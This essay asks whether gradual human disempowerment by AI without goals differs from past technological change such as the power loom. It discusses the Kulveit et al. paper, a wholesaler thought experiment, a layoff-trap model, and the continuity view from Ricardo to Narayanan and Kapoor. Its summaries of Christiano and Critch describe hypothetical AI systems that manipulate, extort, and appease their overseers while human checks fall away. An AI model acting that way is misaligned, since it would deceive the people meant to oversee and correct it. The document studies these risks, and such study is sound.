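# Is gradual disempowerment by AI without goals different from ordinary technological change?

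## What gradual disempowerment means and what it would take to be new

Gradual disempowerment is the stepwise and lasting loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the roles that people played in them. It involves no revolt by machines. Suppose a firm replaces its buyers, planners and managers with software, and in the same city the tax office replaces its inspectors and the newspaper its reporters and editors. The software costs less than the staff did, makes fewer mistakes and, like a spreadsheet, has no goals. The owner, the minister and the publisher all keep their posts. The question is whether this differs from earlier technological change, such as the power loom's replacement of weavers.

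The comparison with the loom is fair. Mechanical looms ruined Britain's hand weavers in the early nineteenth century, even though looms have no goals. If software without goals can do no more than that, the remedies are already known (retraining, pensions, unions and taxes), and talk of humanity losing its place is an exaggeration. People who reject the comparison point out that the mills still needed workers, and the state still needed soldiers and taxpayers. Firms, tax offices and newspapers that need hardly any people would have no precedent in the nineteenth century.

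### Where the term comes from

In January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*, contrasting it with the "abrupt takeover" scenarios common in work on AI safety. In those scenarios, a sudden jump in capability or a coordinated betrayal lets AI systems outmanoeuvre the people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a slow increase in capability would be enough, "without any coordinated power-seeking". Their reason is that institutions have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, officials or audiences. "Gradual" here rules out a single decisive day, but a process of fifteen years would qualify, which is considerably faster than the several decades the power loom took to replace hand weaving.

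The six published the argument again that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. In this version, *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) used the title to state their conclusion that humanity faces existential risk from gradual disempowerment. They also reworded a sentence of the abstract that bears on the question of goals. In January they had written that where institutions already reward outcomes people do not want, AIs may optimise for those outcomes "more aggressively". In July they wrote that AI systems may amplify existing misalignments. Both wordings are compatible with software that has no aims of its own, such as a pricing program that raises rents relentlessly because the landlord set it to maximise income.

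The phrase itself is a little older, and in its earlier use a goal was still part of the story. Eisenpress (2024), in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, a short piece for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale technological risks, described companies that must adopt AI managers or lose to rivals that do, and political parties in the same position. None of this required feelings or consciousness, Eisenpress wrote. But the mechanism was an open-ended goal such as "increase sales", whose pursuit pushes the system to acquire power because power helps with nearly any goal. That is a takeover at walking pace. Without the power-seeking, only the part about competition remains, and it is the part that the agentless version has to work with. The agentless version is the same argument with goals, wants and plans ascribed to people and, in a functional sense, to institutions,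 but never to AI systems. (To say in this functional sense that a state needs taxpayers is to say that it would stop working without them.)

Duvenaud (2025), one of the six, took the idea to a general readership that May in *Will AI make us obsolete?*, writing in The Guardian Weekly that people could lose control of civilisation simply by becoming obsolete, without any plots by machines. In the op-ed's everyday picture, as summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, companies freeze hiring because next year's AI workers will be better, and those who still have jobs spend more and more of the day accepting an assistant's suggestions. The idea reached general news reporting in October 2026 with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. The next day, EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* cautioned that the 2025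 paper presents a scenario without giving a probability or timetable.

Researchers have also applied the word "disempowerment" to individual users of AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) concerns "situational disempowerment" in people's actual use of AI assistants, and links it to gradual disempowerment through an intermediate stage. Before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output drifts away from what people working alone would have valued, important work could stop reflecting human values even while people still hold every job.

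### Catastrophe, alignment and the refusal of goals

Gradual disempowerment could count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because the term also covers other ways of losing humanity's potential. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, defined it as the risk of an outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In 2020, Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives both definitions, along with Ord's comparison to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child suffers nothing that day, but the choice may have closed off many opportunities. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Existential catastrophe*, a collapse of civilisation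 must be global to count, so by the same standard the disempowerment of one country would not be enough.

Philosophers disagree about how to define an existential catastrophe. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define it ex post, by what humanity actually lost, or ex ante, by what its prospects had become. The choice matters for a slow process because, on an ex ante definition, the catastrophe could occur in the year when recovery became very unlikely, long before anyone could confirm that recovery never came.

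*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines disempowerment as humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, and of any realistic means of restoring it, possibly amid material prosperity. The paper distinguishes this from extinction and irreversible collapse, and does not count severe disruption alone as any of the three. The point about prosperity corresponds to Kulveit and colleagues' distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off in absolute terms but control a shrinking part of the economy and its decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs, although the economy as a whole is rich.

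AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people want of them, and a misaligned system does something else. In a modest sense of the word, an aligned system does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts among those wishes tolerably well. In a more demanding sense, it would act on what humanity as a whole would want after long reflection. Software that meets the modest standard could still leave the tax office without human staff, if that is what the minister asked for. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to institutions, so an economy is aligned with human interests to the extent that its ordinary working serves them.

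One reason to leave goals out of the argument is that talk of a machine's desires can obscure the causes of harm by making the danger seem to depend on human-like hostility, as Sienicki and Sienicki argue. The other is that the argument then needs fewer assumptions. If people can lose their influence to software without goals, showing that AI will be docile does not refute the argument.

This refusal narrows what disempowerment can consist of. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarizes three mechanisms that Bales distinguished in 2024. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people; in incapacitation, they undermine people's power to acquire desirable things; in disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. Domination seems to require an agent that dominates, so it does not fit easily into the agentless version of disempowerment. Incapacitation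 and disenfranchisement could both result from software that only performs its assigned tasks.

### What makes technological change ordinary

Ordinary technological change can be defined by four features that its familiar cases share. Some work disappears as machines take over tasks (economists call this the displacement effect). Other work appears that people do better or more cheaply than machines (the reinstatement effect). Those who lose their work are hurt, sometimes for the rest of their lives. Institutions adapt, usually late and under pressure. The power loom had all four features. Hand weavers' earnings collapsed. The mills hired machine minders, mechanics and clerks, but many of the older weavers never got those jobs. Parliament created factory inspectors in 1833. Calling AI ordinary in this sense therefore doesn't imply that it will be painless.

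Some of the early evidence on AI at work also looks like ordinary technological change. According to EconoTimes, a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied more than 20 companies and reported in April 2026 that workers were supervising automated systems more and operating processes by hand less, with no consistent pattern in how skill requirements changed. The International AI Safety Report 2026 classes effects on the job market and threats to human autonomy as systemic risks. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, early signs are that overall employment may not fall, while demand for entry-level workers in creative professions is declining. But we can't learn much about companies that no longer have workers to supervise the machines by studying companies that still do.

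Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out how institutions adapt. On Jedlička's reading, Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh, whose 2025 scenario has smaller harms accumulating until society collapses, all describe feedback that reinforces the risks but none that would check them. Jedlička argues that society in both accounts slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas people have usually resisted technologies that threatened them. This criticism is perhaps half right about Kulveit and colleagues. They do ask why people would not notice and coordinate, and they answer that companies growing rich on AI would spend some of the money on influencing the state and the culture that might otherwise restrain them. That answer may be wrong, but it is a claim about politics that no definition of ordinary change can settle.

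### Four senses of "different"

A change could depart from this pattern in at least four ways, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another without notice.

Gradual disempowerment could work by a new mechanism. The power loom took over one task, and a weaver's son could still dig coal, keep accounts or join the army. A technology that took over weaving and every other job he could turn to would remove the alternatives that made the earlier adjustment possible. That would be new even if it happened slowly and everyone affected received a generous pension.

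Gradual disempowerment could be a familiar kind of technological change, only larger or faster. Suppose AI displaced as many workers in ten years as the mechanisation of farming did in a hundred. New jobs would still replace old ones, but retraining schemes designed for a slower pace might fail. History would then help us predict what happens, but it would be a poor guide to how much change a society can absorb.

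Gradual disempowerment could be irreversible, but that alone would not make it new or harmful. Most people could not return to foraging once farming populations had outgrown what wild food could feed, and few of their descendants regret it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe disempowerment as a sequence in which people transfer consequential authority to AI-mediated processes, meaningful human agency erodes, realistic means of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. Each step needs its own evidence. A tax office that runs on software has delegated a great deal, but it has lost little that it could not recover if officials can overrule the software, trained people are in reserve, and a legislature can change the arrangement.

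Finally, gradual disempowerment could end in catastrophe, in Ord's sense of the word. This doesn't follow from the other differences, since a new mechanism might do nothing worse than leave people idle and comfortable for a long time. Familiar mechanisms can also be catastrophic. Arms races are ancient, but one that ended in a large enough nuclear war could destroy humanity's prospects. Showing that disempowerment by AI without goals is nothing new in kind would therefore not show that it is safe.

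The line between a new mechanism and a larger size is also blurry, because a difference of degree can matter much more once it crosses a threshold. If a mill cuts its staff from a thousand to ten, all of them essential, the ten can still strike, and they may have more leverage than the thousand did. Cutting the ten to none is a far smaller reduction, but it ends the workers' leverage altogether. Wages might behave similarly. Kulveit and colleagues include a chart in which wages rise as automation advances and then collapse before automation is complete. If something like that is right, we would see a long record of rising wages before the threshold whether or not a drop follows, so the record is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems. But a threshold that nobody has crossed leaves no record either, so those who believe in one need some independent reason to think it exists.

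### Three views of the agentless version

The continuity view is that gradual disempowerment by AI without goals is ordinary technological change, perhaps on a large scale, with familiar harms and remedies. An essay from the Hoover Institution expresses this view with the line "We are still driving the story".

According to the concentration view, gradual disempowerment without misaligned AI would leave power in fewer human hands rather than disempower all people. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* takes a similar position.

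On the discontinuity view, replacing people in nearly every role would remove something that every earlier technology left in place. Even a society that had survived the first dangers of advanced AI would then face what *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* treats as a second phase, in which people must keep effective control while AI outcompetes them at essentially everything by a widening margin.

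## The argument restated without goals in the machines

The discontinuity view rests on an argument that Kulveit and colleagues set out as six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures are at present fairly well aligned with human interests, in the sense that they mostly reward and produce what people want. Nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them aligned in two ways: by deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and simply by being needed, because these systems run on human labour and thought.
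3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence shrink, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them go wrong together, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

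Most of the argument depends on the distinction between two kinds of influence. Explicit steering is deliberate action to change a result, such as voting a government out, boycotting a firm or striking. Implicit steering happens without anyone intending it. A government that wants to evict ten thousand families needs bailiffs, clerks and drivers, and some of them will refuse, delay or talk to a journalist. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

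Explicit steering, like the implicit kind, often depends on institutions needing people. A strike is deliberate, but it works only because the employer needs the strikers. A boycott needs customers with money, and most people get their money from wages. Voting is more independent, although a government that ignored the result would still need soldiers and officials willing to cooperate. So when an institution stops needing people, they lose much of their explicit steering along with the implicit kind.

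The argument so far doesn't explain why outcomes would get worse once institutions no longer need people. Such an institution has no particular reason to harm people, and a tax office without staff could go on treating taxpayers exactly as before. In the six claims, the main cause of worse outcomes is bad rewards: targets for profit, votes, security or budgets that already diverge in places from what people want. If the AI has no goals, all the pressure toward worse outcomes has to come from owners, firms and states.

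### Taking the actors out

Kulveit and colleagues do not rely on power-seeking by AI, but their paper describes AI systems as reaping rewards, commanding resources, outcompeting people for land and energy, and, in one passage, owning themselves. Some of this is probably shorthand. One way to check is to rewrite each step using only owners, firms, states, budgets and competition, and see how much of the argument still holds.

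The restated argument has to leave out any aim that the software would pursue on its own account, such as keeping itself running or gathering resources for later use. The software can still have a target that a person chose and can change, such as the lowest cost for a program that orders stock.

The claim that those who follow bad incentives reap the rewards still holds if the AI has no goals. Suppose a health insurer pays a software supplier according to how much its system reduces payouts. The supplier tests thousands of versions of a letter to patients and keeps the ones that lead to fewer appeals. Premiums fall, which attracts customers, and rival insurers buy similar systems. The insurer's shareholders reap the rewards.

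"Commanding resources" is harder to restate without goals, because the phrase covers both deciding how to spend money and being entitled to what the money earns. Firms could let software make nearly all their spending decisions, so that part of the argument still holds. But when a pension fund's software buys a warehouse, the fund owns the warehouse and the rent goes to pensioners. This step of the argument is therefore weaker, since people could decide on almost none of the spending and still be entitled to all of the returns. It would be worrying if nobody at the fund could tell whether the warehouse was a sensible purchase, but the fund would still own it. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* has the same difficulty, because it describes AIs that end up controlling the future and a growing share of its real resources. If the machines have no goals, it is unclear who would be doing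 the controlling.

The competition for land and energy has a precedent that involved no intelligent rival. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted tenants to make room for sheep, because sheep farmers paid higher rents. In the AI version of the argument, firms that run data centres outbid households for land and electricity, because the firms' revenue has grown and the households' wages have not. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, describes a similar path from displaced workers to people who cannot afford basic needs. It classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and not caused by any single agent.

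This step holds for households that live on wages, but not for everyone. The Highland landlords profited from the sheep that replaced their tenants, and the owners of data centres could likewise profit from AI. The owners would be ruined too only if they never took anything out of their businesses. Competition may push them towards this, because a firm that reinvests everything tends to outgrow one that pays dividends, but it seems unlikely to push them so far that they go hungry.

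The restatement fails for AI systems that own themselves, because a program without goals has no use for property. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses corporations that AI systems run and people own, considers the objection that such corporations would hasten gradual disempowerment. A human owner would not naturally let the company's assets serve an AI's private goals, but might offer an AI that performs well a salary, meaning permission to spend some of the assets on those goals. The salary is pointless if the AI has no private goals. A less dramatic possibility remains. Foundations already control large companies in Denmark, and a foundation could in principle let software run both itself and its company. No human shareholder could then decide to sell, though a legislature could still change the law on foundations.

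Outside the economy, the results are mixed. Kulveit and colleagues describe states in which AI takes over administration and security. Without goals in the machines, this means that ministers buy software and drones and so need fewer officials and soldiers. This part of the argument survives, because bailiffs can't block an eviction by refusing to carry it out if software and drones have replaced them. But ministers are people, and they gain the power that the bailiffs lose. The argument is harder to restate for culture, because culture still needs a human audience. Publishers can replace writers with software that produces whatever holds attention longest, but as long as advertisers pay to reach people who buy things, people have to be watching. If machines without goals produced culture mainly for each other, it would look rather like office paperwork, with one program writing reports and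 another summarising them.

The steps about who makes decisions still work fairly well if the machines have no goals, but the steps about who ends up with the property do not. That supports the concentration view, at least until someone shows how owners and ministers would also lose control.

### Ten wholesalers

Kulveit and colleagues name four pressures on firms to hand work to AI. Competitors that delegate more will be faster and cheaper. AI is easy to scale, since a firm can copy a program in minutes but needs years to train a person. Regulation lags behind the technology. People and firms stop investing in human skills once they expect AI to replace those skills. None of these pressures requires a machine with goals, and all four can arise in an ordinary purchasing department.

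In a hypothetical market, ten building-supply wholesalers of roughly equal size each employ a dozen buyers, who choose suppliers and place orders. One wholesaler installs software that forecasts demand and drafts orders, and a buyer approves each draft. Its costs fall by two per cent, and it cuts its prices by one per cent.

Within a year most of the others have copied it, and approval has become the slowest step. Suppliers' quotes hold for a day, and a buyer with four hundred draft orders can't check them all in that time. The first wholesaler drops approval for orders under £5,000, then for orders under £50,000, and nothing bad happens. Suppliers then install software of their own, and quotes begin to change every few minutes. The two wholesalers that still check every order pay higher prices and lose a twentieth of their sales each quarter. After three years they have little more than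 half left, and their owners either sell up or drop the checks. No regulation prevents this, because the rules were written when every firm had buyers and nobody thought to require them. Colleges close their purchasing courses for lack of students. When one owner later has doubts and tries to bring buyers back, there is hardly anyone trained to hire, and no supplier will hold a price overnight.

The loss is hard to price. One of the buyers the software replaced wouldn't order from a factory that locked its fire exits. Another kept a local sawmill in business through a bad winter. No owner wanted these practices to end. An owner could program the software to reject factories that lock their fire exits, and it would apply the rule more reliably than the buyers did. But if the rule raises costs by one per cent and nine rivals don't adopt it, the firm will lose sales unless a law binds all ten.

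Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, give a mathematical model of a similar trap, in which AI appears only as a cheaper way to do a task. There are N identical firms, and each chooses what fraction α of its tasks to automate. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and a number k measures how quickly the difficulty grows. Workers who lose their jobs also spend less. If workers spend a fraction λ of their pay on the industry's goods, and new jobs or benefits replace a fraction η of the pay they lose, the industry loses sales of ℓ = λ(1 − η)w for each automated task. The firm that automated the task bears only ℓ/N of this loss, and its rivals bear the rest. Each firm therefore automates up to

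α = (s − ℓ/N)/k,

whereas the owners as a group would earn most at

α = (s − ℓ)/k.

Suppose the wage is 100, AI costs 30, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.3, the proportions Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use as an illustration. Suppose also that there are ten firms and that k = 100. Each automated task then saves a firm 70 and reduces total sales by 35, of which that firm bears 3.5. Every firm automates 66.5 per cent of its tasks, although the owners would jointly do best at 35 per cent. Compared with no automation, profit per task rises by about 6.1 at the joint optimum but by only about 1.2 where the firms end up, and workers also lose from the extra automation.

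The firms in the model foresee all of this but still automate 66.5 per cent, because that is each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do. A voluntary pact would collapse for the same reason. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also examine retraining, giving workers shares, taxes on capital income and a universal basic income, and find that none of them removes the excess. A tax on each automated task removes it if the tax equals the part of the loss that falls on rivals (31.5 in this example).

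The model is good evidence that a bad result can occur without any machine or executive intending it. It is weaker evidence for gradual disempowerment, because the harm it describes is lost sales, which a government could correct with a single tax. The same logic would apply to human influence only if a firm that lays off workers who are also buyers bore just a small part of the resulting loss of influence. That is plausible for the fire exits, since the people at risk work for someone else, but much less plausible for an owner's control over the firm, because an owner who gives that up bears nearly all of the loss.

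*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a comparable sequence in government. Selective public outrage makes human deliberation look inefficient, so institutions delegate more of it to AI. People's capacities then decline until they can no longer contest the results, although they keep their votes and formal authority. The loss of skill is believable, and it happened to the wholesalers too. The final step from lost skill to a permanent loss of power needs more support than the rest, because officials who keep their legal authority can train new staff, though slowly and at some expense.

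### Earlier versions of the argument

The idea that AI could push people aside without plotting against them predates the 2025 paper. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) gave a reason to expect the drift to be harmful. Trial and error works well on anything people can measure quickly. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try a thousand messages and keep the ones that work. There is no equally quick way to measure whether someone has helped Bob decide if he should vote for her. Machine learning therefore improves persuasion faster than it improves advice, and it makes reducing reported crime easier than preventing crime. For a while, people notice the problem and correct the measures. Christiano suggests that these corrections later become too complicated for human reasoning and must also be made by trial and error. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that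 things have gone wrong.

This helps with the gap noted earlier, because it explains why an institution that no longer needed people might treat them worse instead of carrying on as before. How much of it survives without goals is less clear. Christiano was describing what could happen if developers fail to build AI that tries to do what its operators want, and the corporations in the essay eventually turn to manipulation, extortion and theft. A later summary of the debate carries the blunt heading *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*. Extortion does seem to require something close to a plan. Gaming a statistic does not. A police force that pays its software supplier for every drop in complaints may simply get a longer complaint form. (The essay's other half, on training that happens to select for AI systems that seek influence, falls outside the agentless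 version.)

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, added a way to test whether particular agents matter. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same end no matter who carries out which step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front.

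Critch applies the test to a "production web", a network of automated companies that trade mostly with one another, by telling its story several times with different parties in each role. In one version software replaces the managers first, and in another the engineers. In a further version the banks automate to keep up instead of being bypassed, and countries with strict regulations either loosen them or fall behind. Each time the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Competitive pressure to produce is present in every version. If that pressure is the cause, shutting down one company achieves little, because another will take its place. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, emphasized market structure in a comment on it. He suggested that whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether firms have captured their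 regulators, may explain more than what any particular firm does.

An "agent-agnostic" process can still involve agents. In Critch's stories, the companies' true objectives are opaque products of training, and board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or appeasing it. Without those objectives, the ending is hard to reach. A board might tell its software to stop asking for approval, as the wholesalers did, because rival boards had already done so. But software that followed its instructions would still be working for shareholders who need water, and who would therefore have strong reason to change those instructions.

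Parts of the idea go back further, as Critch acknowledges. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander described an "ascended economy", a self-contained network of companies that operate without people. Turchin and Denkenberger wrote in 2018 that market forces could create such an economy with no agent behind it. In February 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed the term "structural risk" for dangers that come from how a situation is arranged, which people would miss if they looked only for accidents or malicious actors.

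### What the restated argument still assumes

AI has to be cheap. If it cost 97 per task in the example above instead of 30, automating a task would save a firm 3 but cost it 3.5 in lost sales, so no firm would automate. AI also has to be capable enough to handle the exceptions. If one order in fifty still needs a person who understands timber, the wholesaler will keep one, and that person can still refuse to buy from the factory with the locked fire exits. Even if no single advance is transformative, as Kulveit and colleagues allow, many small advances would together have to replace people almost completely.

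The argument also depends on competition. In the layoff model, a monopolist bears the whole loss in sales, so it automates only as much as suits its owners. Many public bodies are in a similar position. A tax office cannot lose taxpayers to a better tax office, and a minister who wants to keep human inspectors can do so by paying their salaries. The restated argument is therefore stronger for wholesalers than for tax offices, although rivalry between states, especially military rivalry, may put pressure on the minister from outside.

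Finally, coordination has to be weak. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that a slow process gives people time to understand it, and that they would have an extremely strong incentive to prevent it if everyone stood to lose all their power. Judging by the layoff model, such an incentive is not enough among firms, because each of them gains by defecting. A legislature can bind all of them at once, so the argument requires that legislatures fail to act or that firms can escape their laws. A tax of 31.5 per task in one country gives firms a reason to move the work to another. Building supplies are heavy and mostly sell close to home, so a single country could probably keep its human buyers in that industry, but doing the same in finance or software would be much harder.

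## The case that this is ordinary technological change

Legislatures have bound whole industries before. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 limited children's hours in most textile mills at once, so an owner who shortened the working day no longer lost orders to a neighbour who didn't. On the continuity view, the spread of AI without goals is another problem of this kind. The argument runs roughly as follows:

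1. AI without goals is a tool. People and organisations decide what to use it for, and they can stop using it.
2. Tools harm people on a large scale through unemployment, inequality and impersonal administration.
3. Earlier technologies caused all three harms, and societies found remedies, such as unemployment insurance, progressive taxation and a right to appeal against officials.
4. None of those technologies ended human control of the economy, the state or culture.
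5. AI without goals will therefore probably do more harm of the same three kinds, perhaps a great deal more, without ending human control.

The argument reduces a grand-sounding danger to three ordinary ones and uses history to predict how they will turn out. Anyone who thinks more is at stake has to name a harm that isn't on the list. Loss of influence may not qualify, because people who lose their jobs have always lost bargaining power as well as pay. The list omits some harms of tools, such as weapons and pollution, but those also have long histories.

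Some scholars hold that the first step is true of today's AI. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models are, like writing and print before them, a new means for people to use information that others have accumulated, and are not primarily intelligent agents. If so, only the agentless version is worth discussing.

But calling AI a tool doesn't settle how many decisions people will hand over to it. A participant in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that chief executives could defer many decisions to many separate AI systems, each competent in a narrow area. And although the ten wholesalers could stop using the tool if they acted together, any one of them could hardly stop alone.

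### Two centuries of worry about work

The economist David Ricardo worked out an early version of the worry in 1821, when he added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy*. He had previously believed that machines benefit every class, and the new chapter gives an example in which they don't. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools. The other £13,000 pays a year's wages, and the workers produce goods worth £15,000, leaving a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine, so the year ends with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of goods. After taking the usual £2,000 profit, the capitalist has £5,500 left for wages instead of £13,000, so more than half the workers lose their jobs, even though the capitalist still has £20,000 in capital and made the same profit.

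Ricardo was describing a possible loss and didn't predict permanent joblessness. He thought cheaper goods would let capitalists save more and eventually hire more, and he opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then go abroad. Over the next eighty years Britain's population more than doubled and employment kept pace, though wages rose little until the 1840s.

In 1930 John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment", meaning job loss that occurs because people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He expected this to be temporary. He wrote that within a hundred years living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher, and a fifteen-hour week might be enough to satisfy people's need to work. His guess about living standards was good, but full-time workers in rich countries still work more than thirty hours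 a week.

In March 1964, a group called the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, wrote to President Johnson that computers and automatic machinery would produce almost unlimited output with little human help. They warned that the link between jobs and incomes was breaking and said the government should guarantee everyone an income. A commission on automation that Congress set up that summer concluded in 1966 that technology eliminates jobs but not work. By then US unemployment had fallen below four per cent. About 70 million Americans had jobs in 1964, and more than twice as many do now.

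Only the 1964 letter is a failed forecast of mass joblessness, because Ricardo's claim was conditional and Keynes was wrong mainly about leisure. The employment record is better evidence. Two centuries of automation have produced no lasting upward trend in unemployment, for reasons that economists understand fairly well. The labour economist David Autor (2024) calls the present fear of fewer jobs misplaced, although three-quarters of American adults in a Gallup poll shared it. Jacobin's *The Problem With AI Is About Power, Not Technology* (2024) also treats AI as similar to earlier machinery, but argues that employers will use it to break jobs into simpler and worse ones, as they have used machines since the industrial revolution.

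The most important part of the continuity view is the claim that people find new work whenever machines take the old. If that remains true, firms and states will go on needing people, and gradual disempowerment would stop near the start. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud concedes that there is always more valuable work to do, and that in principle people could always find employment "at some wage". But he argues that this is not enough to reassure us. One weakness is that the wage may be too low to cover rent.

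### Out of control without machine minds

People complained of being ruled by their own creations long before computers existed. In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx observed that a craftsman uses a tool, whereas in a factory the machine sets the pace and the worker serves it. The laws of the market also act on the individual capitalist as an outside force, because competition compels every owner to cut costs and expand, whatever their character. The ten wholesalers are in the same position, which already existed in Marx's time without artificial intelligence.

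Max Weber made a similar observation about bureaucracy. In a fully developed bureaucracy, he argued, officials apply rules without regard to persons, and no individual official can stop the organisation or change its course. Ministers lack the expertise of the officials under them, and a foreign occupier can keep the bureaucracy running by replacing only the people at the top. In 1918 Weber called bureaucratic organisation a living machine. He wrote that, together with the lifeless machines of the factory, it was building a structure of bondage that people might one day have to inhabit as helplessly as the peasants of ancient Egypt. His remedy was a parliament with the power to question officials and see their files.

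If Weber was right that officials act like cogs, replacing them with software would change less than the discontinuity view implies. Some bailiffs refuse to carry out an eviction, but most do not. Fifteen years after Weber's warning, most of the German civil service kept working under Hitler. That precedent is not comforting, but it supports the continuity view on the question of novelty.

Seventy years ago, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul described something very close to disempowerment with no agent behind it. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he used the word "technique" for all the methods by which people rationally pursue efficiency, from assembly lines to propaganda. He argued that once one method proves more efficient than another, the choice is already made, and even the people at the top only register the result. This overstates the case, since countries with the same technology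 have made quite different choices about nuclear power, for example.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner asked in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) what people could sensibly mean by saying that technology is out of control. He didn't think machines had wills. One of his answers was "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have built. A large technical organisation looks for missions that fit its equipment, influences the politicians who are supposed to regulate it, and encourages the needs it serves. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that grow rich from AI to do much the same.

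In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick applies to AI an example from Winner's later essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that only the larger growers could afford. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 to about 600, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared. The machine wasn't faulty, and nobody misused it. Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in lawsuits over AI, expects AI to erode liberal democracy in the same way, by working as intended. This would require no malign actors, because AI only has to amplify existing trends, especially the concentration of capital. Butterick therefore accepts most of the history behind the continuity view but doesn't find it reassuring.

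### AI as normal technology

The best-known recent argument that AI is a continuation of ordinary technological change is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy. But they expect this to take decades, because before a new AI method affects society, somebody has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change around it.

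Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electric motor. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. The gains came only when factory owners redesigned whole buildings around the production line, which required new ways of hiring, training and supervising workers. Narayanan and Kapoor saw early signs of a similar delay with AI. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

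Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control of AI, and they expect this to become a larger part of people's work. Just as factory workers moved from manual labor to monitoring and programming machines, people in more and more jobs would tell AI systems what to do and check the results. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a person to approve every decision. If someone had to, they write, either that person would become a rubber stamp or a less careful competitor would win, which is roughly what happened to the wholesalers. They prefer methods that take less time, such as periodic audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks unusual, circuit breakers, and making actions reversible.

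These methods would have helped the wholesalers. A quarterly audit costs far less than approving four hundred orders a day, and an auditor could check for factories with locked fire exits. But someone would have to be willing to pay for that check. Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on market forces here, arguing that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. That gives firms a reason to keep whatever control prevents costly errors, but not to keep control that protects people outside the firm, or to keep checking once the software makes fewer errors than the checkers.

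Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the first of these problems with examples of regulation working. Garment factories, meatpackers and steamboat operators all once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the cost. More recently, Waymo, the self-driving car company with the strongest reputation for safety, pulled ahead, while its less careful rival Cruise lost its licence. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently. Companies competed to make their feeds more compelling, regulators acted slowly, and researchers still disagree about how much harm resulted. Unlike a car crash, the gradual loss of influence over an economy has no specific time, place or manufacturer, so it looks more like social media, where by their own account the usual remedies worked badly.

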